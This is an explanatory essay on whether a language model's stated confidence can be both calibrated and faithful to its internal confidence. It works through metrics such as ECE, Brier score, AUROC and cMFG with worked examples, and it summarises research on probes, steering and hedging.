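# Can a language model's stated confidence be both calibrated and faithful, and can its internal representations correct it?

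## What does it mean for a stated confidence to be calibrated, and to be faithful?

A large language model is a program that continues text, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people ask them factual, medical and legal questions. Their wrong answers sound about as fluent and assured as their right ones, so users and developers often ask the model how sure it is. It replies with a number ("80%") or a hedge ("I think so, but I'm not certain"). Researchers mostly call this *verbalised confidence*, or more plainly, *stated confidence*.

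A stated confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the model is right, so about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence should be correct. It is *faithful* if it matches the uncertainty inside the model. Neither property implies the other. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that most existing work tests only calibration. To illustrate why calibration matters, Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, imagine a model that tells a physician it is 95% confident about a diagnosis it gets right only 40% of the time. The case for caring about faithfulness depends on what "inside the model" means.

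### How a model arrives at an answer

Models read and write *tokens*, words or fragments of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes each layer as containing attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes the vector at each position. Both add their output to the incoming vector. The vector at a given token after a given layer is a *hidden state*, or activation. Researchers can record this intermediate result, or overwrite it and let the calculation continue.

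After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the latest token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the question is when Barack Obama was born, it might put 0.9 on "1961" and spread the rest over other years. Software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again for the next one. *Greedy decoding* always picks the most probable token. *Sampling* draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs.

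These probabilities come close to measuring a model's confidence when the answer is a single token. In longer answers, they mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. Liang and colleagues give the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10", which are the same answer but split the probability between them.

When a model states a confidence such as "80%", it samples those tokens as it samples any others, and nothing in the architecture forces them to match the probabilities behind the answer. Researchers usually prompt for a number, or for a class such as "Almost certain" from a fixed list, as *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) does. Hedges in an ordinary answer, such as "probably", have to be converted into numbers. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024)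 does this by scoring a claim's *decisiveness*, which is the probability a reader would give to the claim being true, based on the wording alone.

### Three numbers for each question

For any question, write *s* for the stated confidence, *c* for the model's internal confidence and *a* for its accuracy.

Accuracy is the easiest to measure. Miao and Ungar ask the model each question 50 times with different random seeds and use the share of correct answers as its accuracy on that question. With only one attempt per question, each result is 1 or 0, so a rate can only be calculated over a group of questions.

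Researchers cannot observe internal confidence directly, so they estimate it from token probabilities, agreement among repeated samples, or hidden states. These estimates may disagree, and they may not measure quite the same thing. Liang and colleagues distinguish *uncertainty*, the spread of what the model might produce, from *confidence*, the belief that an answer is correct. When *c* is estimated by sampling, a value of 0.9 means that nine in ten new answers would not contradict this one, so a model that repeats the same mistake on every run has *c* = 1 and *a* = 0. But a user who reads "I'm 90% sure" will take it as a 90% chance that the answer is right.

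Calibration compares *s* with *a*. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) defines a predictor as perfectly calibrated if, for every value it gives, the event happens at exactly that rate among the cases with that value. For example, it rains on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast of rain. Faithfulness compares *s* with *c*. Yona and colleagues (2024) proposed scoring it as 1 minus the absolute gap between the two, averaged over the claims in a response. Some later work, including *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026), calls this match "faithful calibration", an unfortunate name because the match doesn't depend on correctness. A single answer can be unfaithful, but a single right or wrong outcome can't show whether a stated confidence of 70% was well calibrated.

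### Twenty questions

Suppose a model answers twenty questions. Its internal confidence is 0.9 on ten of them, and it gets nine of those right. On the other ten, its internal confidence is 0.5, and it gets five right. If it states 0.9 on the first ten and 0.5 on the rest, its stated confidence is both calibrated and faithful.

Now suppose the model states 0.7 every time. It is right on 14 of 20 questions, or 70%, so it is still perfectly calibrated. But it is unfaithful by 0.2 on every question, since its stated confidence is too low on ten and too high on the other ten. Gopalan and Hu note that a predictor that always gives the average is perfectly calibrated, and *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that attaches 0.6 to every answer. With the same confidence on every answer, the user can't tell which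 ten to rely on and which ten to check.

If instead only five of the first ten answers were right, and the internal confidence stayed the same, stating 0.9 and 0.5 would be as faithful as before but no longer calibrated. Always stating 0.99 would be neither faithful nor calibrated in either case.

| Stated confidence | Average gap from internal confidence | Calibration error if 9 of the first 10 are right | Calibration error if 5 of the first 10 are right |
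|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on the first ten, 0.5 on the rest | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 on all | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 on all | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.99 on all | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.49 |

The changed example is plausible. In their 2024 paper, Yona and colleagues imagine a model trained on data from conspiracy channels that has thoroughly absorbed some falsehoods. To be calibrated, the model would have to hedge those claims heavily, but the hedging would misrepresent its internal state. The 2026 paper calls confident errors of this kind "honest mistakes", which only better knowledge can fix.

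Yona and colleagues favour faithfulness over calibration as the target, partly because it is more feasible. Useful calibration requires a model to separate its true claims from its false ones, and models are bad at this in the cases where a warning matters most. A model that can't separate them can still be calibrated, but only by hedging every claim equally. Faithfulness depends instead on the model's internal confidence, which is in principle always available to it.

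I don't think this settles it for the user, who after all has to act on the answer.

In Gopalan and Hu's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1, and going without one in the rain incurs a loss of 0.9. Someone with a perfect forecaster should then carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 0.1. The same rule is optimal with any calibrated forecaster, however crude, for someone who has only the forecast to go on. A faithful report comes with no such guarantee. In the changed example, a user who checks every answer below 0.8 and trusts the rest would trust ten answers, five of them wrong.

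### When one statement can be both

So it would be good to have both, and there is a simple condition under which faithfulness brings calibration along with it. Let ECE, the expected calibration error, be the average gap between a confidence and the rate of right answers among questions with that confidence. If *s* depends on the question only through *c*, so that questions with equal internal confidence always get the same statement, then

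ECE(*s*) ≤ ECE(*c*) + mean |*s* − *c*|.

To see why, take all the questions on which the model states 0.8. Because *s* depends only on *c*, this group consists of whole levels of internal confidence, perhaps everything at 0.75 and everything at 0.85. For each question in the group, the accuracy at its level minus 0.8 splits into two parts:

(accuracy at that level − *c*) + (*c* − *s*).

The group's calibration gap is the absolute value of the average of these sums, and it can't exceed the average of |accuracy at that level − *c*| plus the average of |*c* − *s*|. Averaged over all groups, the first term becomes ECE(*c*) and the second becomes the mean gap between stated and internal confidence.

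When *s* equals *c*, the last term is zero, so a faithful report is exactly as well calibrated as the internal confidence behind it. The table shows that the bound can be tight. In the changed example, always stating 0.99 gives an error of 0.49, which is the 0.20 already in *c* plus the 0.29 that the statement adds. But the bound is only an upper limit, so a large gap between *s* and *c* doesn't imply a large calibration error. The constant 0.7 has a large gap from *c* and no calibration error.

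The inequality can fail without the condition on *s*, as a two-point example in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) shows. In terms of confidence, suppose a model has *c* = 0.5 on two questions and always gets the first right and the second wrong. It states 0.51 on the first and 0.49 on the second. Its internal confidence is perfectly calibrated and the average gap between *c* and *s* is 0.01, but ECE(*s*) is 0.49, because answers stated at 0.51 are always right and answers stated at 0.49 are always wrong. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) attributes such jumps to splitting a group that previously shared one prediction.

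This failure is strange because the statement carries *more* information about correctness than the internal confidence does. The condition can be looser than it first appears, since the proof still works if *s* varies for other reasons, such as sampling noise, provided that *s* adds no information about correctness beyond what *c* already contains. Błasiok and colleagues also propose a measure without the jump, the average distance from a predictor to the nearest perfectly calibrated one. The corresponding inequality for that distance, stated in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), needs no extra condition. By this measure, the 0.49 and 0.51 in the example are only 0.01 away from perfect calibration.

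If internal confidence *c* is miscalibrated, stated confidence *s* can't be both perfectly calibrated and perfectly faithful. Suppose the model uses a different statement for each level of *c*. Then *c* also depends only on *s*, so the two can swap places in the inequality, and the mean gap must be at least ECE(*c*) − ECE(*s*). Making *s* better calibrated than *c* therefore makes it less faithful by at least the same amount. To achieve both, the calibration of *c* itself has to improve.

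### Agreement and cause

So far, we have treated faithfulness as agreement between stated confidence and internal confidence, *c*. The two can agree even when the model doesn't use its internal confidence to produce the statement. Suppose the first ten questions concern famous people and the other ten obscure ones, and the model has learned to state 0.9 for famous names and 0.5 for obscure names. Its statements agree perfectly with *c*, but internal confidence plays no part in producing them. Yona and colleagues (2026) warn about this kind of shortcut, giving the example of a model that hedges whenever a prompt contains rare entities.

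Changing the model reveals the shortcut. If engineers train the model on biographies of the obscure people, *c* rises to 0.9 on those questions, but the model still states 0.5 out of habit. If internal confidence caused the stated confidence, the stated confidence would have risen too.

Research on introspection in models makes the same distinction. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, requires a self-report to be both accurate and *grounded*, meaning it would change if the internal state were different. A model that describes itself as a transformer may be accurate only because it was trained to say so. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) also limits the word "introspection" to reports with a causal connection to the state they describe. Papers use these terms differently, however. Atkinson, Plunkett and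 Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, use "faithfulness" for agreement alone and "grounding" for the causal link, while in work on written reasoning a "faithful" explanation is one that represents the process behind the answer.

Testing whether a model's internal state causes its stated confidence requires an intervention. Kumaran and colleagues took the hidden state just after the answer in a low-confidence trial of the model Gemma 3 27B and transplanted it into a high-confidence trial. Stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the receiving trial hadn't changed. The shift was larger than in control swaps between trials of similar confidence, which accounted for the disturbance that any transplant creates. This is good evidence that something in that hidden state drives the stated confidence, but it doesn't show that the stated confidence matches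 the model's internal confidence.

A model could state 0.95 whenever its internal confidence *c* is 0.9 and 0.90 whenever *c* is 0.5. Internal confidence would completely determine the stated number, but that number would be far too high on the harder questions. This defect is fairly benign, because anyone who learns the scale can convert the numbers back. *Don't Ask* (2026), a study of numeric self-ratings of internal states, found a less benign pattern. Steering (adding a chosen vector to the hidden states) moved the ratings in the expected direction, but the ratings were not specific to the state in question, and the rating question itself disturbed that state.

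A model's reports can also come to match its behavior and share a cause with it at the same time. Atkinson and colleagues trained a model to make choices for fictional characters according to hidden preference weights, but never trained it to report those weights. Early in training, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the weights, while its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. These correlations later rose to 0.92 and 0.83. In 32 matched pairs of models, those with accurate reports used more similar internal components for choosing and reporting, with an average similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 for the others. The setting is narrow and concerns preferences, not confidence, but the results suggest that researchers can look for a shared mechanism separately from checking whether a report is accurate.

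The distinction matters most when someone edits the model from outside, and the effect depends on which part they edit. Suppose an engineer steers the model's internal confidence, raising *c* from 0.5 to 0.9 on the second ten questions of the original example. If the stated confidence is causally faithful, it also rises to 0.9. It still matches the internal confidence, but only five of those ten answers are right, so it is no longer calibrated. Such an edit can also change the model's behavior. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), steering Gemma 3 27B from low to high confidence cut the share of questions it declined to answer from 66.5% to 7.0%.

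Other edits change the stated confidence. Miao and Ungar train a *probe*, a small regression that estimates accuracy from the hidden states, and then steer the stated number to match that estimate. They do this in a separate pass in which the model only rates its confidence, so the pass that solves the problem is unchanged. In a sense, the hidden state then causes the stated number, because a different hidden state would give a different estimate and so a different number. But this causal link depends on the probe and the steering, which are outside the model, and without them the model goes back to stating the old number.

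Miao and Ungar fit the probe to records of which answers were right, so its reading estimates *a* from the model's hidden states. Matching *s* to a good reading should improve calibration whether or not the model itself uses the same information. It improves faithfulness only if the reading is also a fair estimate of *c*, and a low calibration error can't establish that.

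## How is calibration measured, and when does a good score mislead?

Researchers measure calibration from a list of answers, each with a confidence *s* and an outcome *y*, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They usually summarise the list with expected calibration error (ECE), the Brier score and AUROC.

### Three scores on ten answers

To calculate ECE, researchers sort the answers into *bins* by confidence, usually ten or fifteen bins of equal width. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the formula that most papers still use:

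ECE = Σ (*n_b* / *n*) × |accuracy in bin *b* − average confidence in bin *b*|

Here *n_b* is the number of answers in bin *b* and *n* is the total. The Brier score is the average of (*s* − *y*)² over all answers, without bins. A right answer at 0.9 confidence scores 0.01, and a wrong one scores 0.81.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain it as the share of bets you would win by betting that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. A tie counts as half a win.

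Suppose a model gives these ten answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.16 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.22, and the Brier score is 2.32 / 10 = 0.232. For AUROC, the five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 16 pairs, and the two answers tie in 7. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (16 + 3.5) / 25 = 0.78.

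A *reliability diagram* plots the accuracy in each bin against the average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model would have all its points on the diagonal. Here all three lie below it, so the model is overconfident in every bin. ECE is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin contains. In this example, the point at 0.4 looks the most alarming, but it is based on two answers.

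### Why it pays to state the true probability

Suppose an answer has probability *q* of being right and the model states *s*. Its expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *s*)² + (1 − *q*)*s*² = (*s* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term doesn't depend on *s*, and the squared term is zero only when *s* = *q*, so stating the true probability is the only way to minimise the expected score. Statisticians call a score with this property a *strictly proper scoring rule*, and this property is why some training methods use the Brier score as a reward.

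Other plausible penalties can reward a model for misstating its confidence. With the absolute error |*s* − *y*|, a model with a 70% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.42 if it states 0.7 but only 0.30 if it states 1, so it does best by exaggerating. ECE has a different weakness, which is that many uninformative forecasts achieve an ECE of 0, just as the true probabilities do.

The *q* in this proof is the probability that governs the outcomes, which is the model's accuracy, not its internal confidence. Suppose a model has an internal confidence of 0.9 but is right half the time. Its average Brier score is 0.41 if it states 0.9 and 0.25 if it states 0.5, where lower is better. If the expected score were calculated from the model's internal confidence instead, stating 0.9 would be best. When accuracy and internal confidence differ, optimising the Brier score therefore pulls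 the stated confidence towards accuracy and away from faithfulness.

### Splitting the Brier score

The same algebra works for a group of answers with the same stated confidence *s_k*, if *a_k* is the accuracy in that group. The group's average Brier score is (*s_k* − *a_k*)² + *a_k*(1 − *a_k*). Averaging over all groups, and writing *ā* for the overall accuracy, gives

Brier = mean (*s_k* − *a_k*)² − mean (*a_k* − *ā*)² + *ā*(1 − *ā*).

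The calibration term, often called *reliability*, is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The subtracted term, *resolution*, measures discrimination, and is large when the model's high-confidence answers are right much more often than its low-confidence ones. The third term, *ā*(1 − *ā*), depends only on the base rate of right answers. For the ten answers, the three terms give 0.057 − 0.075 + 0.25 = 0.232.

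The split can show where an improvement comes from. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, compared the stated confidence of Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, with the reading of a probe on its hidden states. On the trivia questions of the TriviaQA dataset, the Brier score was 0.184 for the stated confidence and 0.081 for the probe. The calibration term fell from 0.052 to 0.001, while resolution rose from 0.059 to 0.116. So about half of the gain came from a better scale and half from better separation of right and wrong answers. (Their terms don't add up exactly, because answers in the same bin can have different confidences.)

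### Calibrated and useless

A model that is right 20% of the time and always states 20% confidence has an ECE of 0, because its answers all fall in one bin where confidence equals accuracy. Its Brier score is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. Its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing, because every correct answer has the same stated confidence as every incorrect one.

This model has better ECE and Brier scores than the one in the table, which scored 0.22 and 0.232. But a user of the model in the table could avoid two errors by discarding the two answers with a stated confidence of 0.4, while a constant forecast gives no basis for choosing which answers to discard. This model's Brier score comes entirely from the base-rate term, 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which is low because the model is usually wrong and its outcomes are therefore predictable.

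*Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a constant forecast can be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones, and *CALIBER* (2026) therefore reports AUROC alongside ECE and the Brier score. AUROC also matters for steering results such as those in *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), which reports a best ECE of 0.018 with a Brier score of 0.161 but no AUROC. A constant forecast of 20% would score about the same on a model that is right 20% of the time.

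AUROC alone can also mislead. A model that states 0.99 confidence on every right answer and 0.98 on every wrong one has a perfect AUROC of 1. But if half its answers are wrong, its ECE is 0.485, because all the answers fall into the top bin, where the average confidence is 0.985 and the accuracy is 0.5.

A high AUROC can also come from separating easy questions from hard ones. That helps a user decide which questions to check, but it doesn't help them choose between several answers to the same question. Xi and colleagues therefore also calculated AUROC within questions, using only questions the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. For Qwen3-14B, the probe scored 0.65 on this measure, and its within-question AUROC was below its overall AUROC on all four datasets.

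### What rescaling can repair

One remedy for a consistently overconfident model is to learn a function that maps its stated confidence levels to better ones. Guo and colleagues describe the common methods, all of which need a separate set of answers with known outcomes.

*Platt scaling* converts a confidence *s* into log-odds, *z* = ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)), and outputs σ(*az* + *b*), where σ converts log-odds back into a probability and *a* and *b* are fitted to the outcomes. *Temperature scaling* divides *z* by a single number *T*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that when there are only two outcomes, this is Platt scaling with *b* = 0. *Isotonic regression* fits the non-decreasing step function closest to the outcomes.

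With *T* = 2, the confidences in the table become 0.75, 0.60 and 0.45. The highest is now exactly right, but the lowest has moved the wrong way, because temperature scaling with *T* above 1 pulls everything towards 0.5. The *b* in Platt scaling can correct for this by shifting all the confidences down. Isotonic regression would map the three levels to 0.75, 0.50 and 0, reducing the ECE from 0.22 to 0 and the Brier score from 0.232 to 0.175 while leaving the AUROC at 0.78. This is only an illustration, since ten answers are too few to fit a function to in practice.

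Rescaling confidences with a strictly increasing function leaves AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on their order. Isotonic regression can map neighbouring levels to the same number, which creates ties and may change AUROC slightly, but it can't move a right answer above a wrong one that was ranked higher. Rescaling can remove the Brier score's calibration term, but it can't add resolution.

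For multiple-choice questions, temperature scaling acts on the probabilities of all the options together. It never changes which option is most likely, but it can change how questions rank by confidence. Suppose a model gives the three options of one question probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and splits its probability evenly between two options of another. At *T* = 2, the top probability falls to 0.46 on the first question but stays at 0.5 on the second.

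Rescaling works well when the new questions resemble the ones used for fitting. Guo and colleagues reduced the ECE of a 110-layer image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3% with temperature scaling. When Xi and colleagues applied isotonic regression to Qwen3-14B's stated confidence on TriviaQA, its ECE fell from 0.178 to 0.013 and its AUROC stayed at 0.825. When they applied the same function to three other datasets, the average ECE was 0.274.

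### When the base rate shifts

That failure occurred partly because Qwen3-14B answered 73% of the TriviaQA questions correctly but averaged only 26% on the other datasets. Even a perfect calibration function becomes inaccurate when the base rate of correct answers changes.

After isotonic regression, the ten earlier answers had confidences of 0.75, 0.50 and 0, and half of them were right. Suppose the model now faces harder questions and gets only 20% right, but the confidences are distributed as before among its right answers and among its wrong ones. The overall odds of being right fall from 1:1 to 1:4, so the odds at 0.75 fall from 3:1 to 3:4, an accuracy of 43%. At 0.50, accuracy falls to 20%. The ECE rises from 0 to 0.21, but AUROC is still 0.78 because it compares right answers with wrong ones and doesn't depend on how many there are of each.

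The Brier score can improve even when the confidence estimates get worse. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, Qwen3-14B was right only 6.6% of the time. The probe's Brier score there was 0.076, slightly better than its 0.081 on TriviaQA. But the base-rate term, which is the score for stating the base rate every time, was only 0.061. The probe did worse than that because its calibration error of 0.019 outweighed its resolution of 0.004. Its AUROC was still about 0.70, so it ranked correct answers above incorrect ones better than chance, even though its confidence values were off. I would distrust any comparison of Brier scores across datasets that leaves out the base-rate term.

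### Bins and small samples

ECE can depend heavily on the choice of bins. In the first section's two-question example, the model states 0.51 confidence on the question it always gets right and 0.49 on the one it always gets wrong. With ten equal-width bins, the boundary at 0.5 separates the two confidences, and the ECE is 0.49. With fifteen, both fall into the middle bin, where the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.5, so the ECE is 0.

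Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that the calibration error measured with binned confidences is never higher than the true error and can be lower, because errors in opposite directions cancel out within a bin. In their experiments, a rescaled image classifier had a calibration error of about 0.02 with fifteen bins, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as high. Errors in the same direction don't cancel, so the ten answers in the table, where the model is overconfident at every level, have an ECE of 0.22 even in a single bin. The choice of bins therefore matters less for a grossly overconfident model than for one that is nearly calibrated.

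Small samples have the opposite effect and make ECE too high. If a perfectly calibrated model states 0.7 for each of ten answers in a bin, the observed accuracy will differ from 0.7 by 0.11 on average. The average difference falls to about 0.04 with 100 answers and about 0.01 with 1,000. ECE uses the absolute difference in each bin, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel. Xi and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.015 for their probe on 10,000 TriviaQA responses. When they drew ten random samples of 500 from the same responses, ECE ranged from 0.028 to 0.053, while AUROC and the Brier score were more stable.

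Those 10,000 responses are ten attempts at each of 1,000 questions, and attempts at the same question tend to succeed or fail together. Treating the responses as independent would make the results look more certain than they are. Sarfati and colleagues calculate their error margins by resampling whole questions, keeping all ten attempts at each.

Missing confidence values can distort the sample too. On the NQ-open dataset, Qwen3-14B gave a valid confidence in only 72% of its responses, and all three scores exclude the rest. If a model tends to omit its confidence on questions it handles poorly, the scores will make it look better than it is.

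### Better estimates of calibration error

Several methods deal with the choice of bins. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) finds that bins with equal numbers of answers give a less biased estimate than bins of equal width. It also proposes ECE-sweep, which uses the largest number of bins for which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) applies ECE-sweep to language models. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) uses smooth ECE, which replaces bins with a weighted average over nearby confidences, so a small change in confidence can't move an answer into a different bin.

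Kumar and colleagues recommend an estimator from meteorology that corrects for small samples. In each bin, it subtracts an estimate of the error due to sampling noise, *â*(1 − *â*) / (*n_b* − 1), from the squared gap, where *â* is the observed accuracy. The number of answers needed for a reliable result grows with the square root of the number of bins, rather than in proportion to the number of bins as it does without the correction. This guarantee covers squared calibration error, and for ordinary ECE they offer only a heuristic correction.

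Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, measure calibration without bins. They sort the answers by confidence, multiply each error (*y* − *s*) by the error of the next answer in the list, and average the products. If the model is calibrated, each error is zero on average and independent of its neighbour, so the products also average zero, even in a small sample. If the model is overconfident by 0.2 throughout, they average about 0.04, the square of the gap. Their measure, rankECE, has no settings and on average never exceeds the true squared calibration error.

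An estimate of calibration error can fall short of the true error when accuracy jumps up and down between neighbouring confidences. No method can avoid this entirely. Chatterjee and Barber restate a theorem for cases where confidence can take any value in some interval around *c*. It shows that any estimator of squared calibration error will, in some case, be off on average by at least *c*(1 − *c*) / 2, no matter how many answers it uses. At *c* = 0.5, that is 0.125.

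This theorem applies to probes, which output continuous values, but not to a model that states whole percentages. If the model uses only a dozen numbers, researchers can give each its own bin. Overconfidence at one number then can't cancel out underconfidence at another within the same bin, and sampling noise is the only problem left.

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, define calibration error as the largest improvement in a suitable loss that rescaling could achieve. They estimate it by fitting a rescaling function on part of the data and measuring the improvement on the rest. A poor function misses some of the possible improvement, so on average the estimate is never too high. They compared 17 estimators on data with a known true error. Most of those fitted and evaluated on the same answers overestimated ordinary ECE in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for versions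 of V-ECE.

In estimating ordinary ECE, though, the recommended version of V-ECE was statistically tied in overall accuracy with plain ECE using fifteen bins of equal size. The tests used classifiers for tabular data, with a median true error of 0.012. These refinements matter when errors are that small, but they would hardly affect the gap between an ECE of 0.54 and one of 0.11.

V-ECE can also split the error into overconfidence and underconfidence, but it defines these terms unusually. It treats a confidence of 0.3 as 70% confidence that the answer is wrong. If only 20% of such answers are right, V-ECE classes the model as underconfident, although most people would call it overconfident.

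### One attempt or many

Xi and colleagues score the confidence in each response against whether that response was right. Another option is to score it against *empirical accuracy*, the share of right answers over many attempts at the same question (Miao and Ungar use 50). Both can be called Brier scores, but they measure different things.

If a model states confidence *s* on a question where its accuracy is *a*, its expected Brier score is (*s* − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*) against a single outcome and (*s* − *a*)² against the exact accuracy. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.9 on half the questions and 0.5 on the other half, and states exactly that each time. Its Brier score is 0.17 against single outcomes and 0 against exact accuracy. If accuracy were estimated from ten attempts per question, sampling noise would raise the second score to about 0.017. A Brier score of 0.10 in one paper may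 therefore reflect worse confidence estimates than a score of 0.20 in another, so readers need to know what each was scored against to compare them.

The choice between single outcomes and empirical accuracy also affects how the constant forecast scores. If a model always gets the same fifth of the questions right and always fails the rest, stating 0.2 every time scores 0.16 against either and doesn't show the user which answers are right. But if the model has a 20% chance on every question, the same statement scores 0 against empirical accuracy. It is then the best possible forecast for each question, and its AUROC of 0.5 is a fault only if something in the individual attempts reveals which ones succeeded.

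## How is faithfulness to internal confidence measured, and how do models score?

To score faithfulness, researchers have to estimate both the confidence a model expresses and its internal confidence, whereas they can check calibration against an answer key. Most of this work builds on the method Yona and colleagues (2024) proposed for factual questions.

### Scoring one response

The method splits a response into *assertions*, the separate claims it makes. A second language model, the judge, extracts them and scores the decisiveness of each from 0 to 1. In the examples included in the judge's instructions, a claim introduced by "I think" gets 0.8, and an answer that places an event in "either the first or second episode" of a series becomes two assertions at 0.5 each.

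To estimate internal confidence, the researchers ask the model the same question 20 more times and have the judge compare each new answer with the original assertion. Internal confidence is the share of new answers that don't contradict the original assertion. They preferred this to the stricter test of whether two answers imply each other, because models often add detail. If half the samples say that Obama was born in Hawaii and half say Honolulu, the stricter test would find disagreement even though the model isn't really in doubt.

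The faithfulness of the response is then 1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and internal confidence.

Suppose a model is asked about Barack Obama and makes three claims, one of them hedged. The numbers here are invented.

| Assertion | Decisiveness | New answers that contradict it | Internal confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He is an American politician | 1.0 | 0 of 20 | 1.00 | 0 |
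| "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure" | 0.6 | 3 of 20 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| He has published nine books | 1.0 | 11 of 20 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The average gap is 0.80 / 3 = 0.27, so the faithfulness is 0.73. The model hedged the birth year too much and the books too little, and both errors lower the score in the same way.

A longer response can score higher even if its errors remain, because the score depends on the average gap across its claims. If the model added three more claims as obvious as the first, the average gap would halve and the score would rise to 0.87. Yona and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by asking questions that need only one assertion.

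The researchers exclude original responses that decline to answer, but if one of the 20 new answers declines, they count it as not contradicting the original. A model that names a film director once and then declines 20 times therefore wrongly gets an internal confidence of 1 in that name.

The judge's verdicts on contradiction look reliable. On 100 examples, confidence values based on them correlated at 0.97 with values based on the researchers' own labels. Decisiveness is harder to score. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) added hedges to 300 short answers, using hedges whose meaning people had rated in a survey, and compared the judge's scores with those ratings. The correlation was 0.210 with the 2024 set-up and 0.665 with a different judge and prompt.

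### Averaging over confidence levels

Yona and colleagues use the term mean faithful generation (MFG) for the average faithfulness of a model's responses across a dataset. A model that never hedges has a decisiveness of 1 on every response, so its MFG equals its average internal confidence. Its MFG might be 0.9 on easy questions and 0.6 on hard ones without any change in its wording.

Their main measure, cMFG (the *c* stands for "conditional"), removes this advantage. It sorts responses into ten bins by internal confidence, averages faithfulness within each bin, and then averages the ten results, so every level of confidence counts equally. A model that never hedges now scores about 0.05 in the lowest bin and 0.95 in the highest, and 0.5 overall.

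Yona and colleagues take 0.5 as the baseline for wording that is unrelated to confidence, and Yona and colleagues (2026) describe it the same way. That is correct for a model that always sounds certain, but it isn't correct in general. Suppose a model gives every answer the same decisiveness *d*. If internal confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average gap is the area of two triangles, *d*²/2 and (1 − *d*)²/2, so

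cMFG = 1 − (*d*² + (1 − *d*)²) / 2.

At *d* = 1 this is 0.5. In the survey that these papers use, people read "likely" as a probability of 0.71, so a model that put "likely" in front of every answer would score 0.71. With "about even", which people read as 0.51, it would score 0.75. A decisiveness drawn at random between 0 and 1 would score 0.67 on average. Under these policies, a reader couldn't tell which answers the model is sure of. Only a cMFG above 0.75 rules them all out, and none of the scores below is that high.

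### What models score

Yona and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three Gemini models on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and PopQA, which asks about often obscure people and works. With an ordinary prompt, the models never hedged, and their cMFG was between 0.52 and 0.57. An instruction to hedge when uncertain raised Gemini Ultra to 0.70 on PopQA and GPT-4 to 0.58. Adding four demonstrations raised GPT-4 further, to 0.63, but lowered Gemini Ultra to 0.53.

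The researchers also plotted decisiveness against confidence for two of the best combinations and found only a weak correlation. Models hedged some answers they gave every time and stated some inconsistent ones decisively. The weak correlation is better evidence of unfaithfulness than the scores, since a score of 0.70 could come from decisiveness that partly tracks confidence or from indiscriminate hedging.

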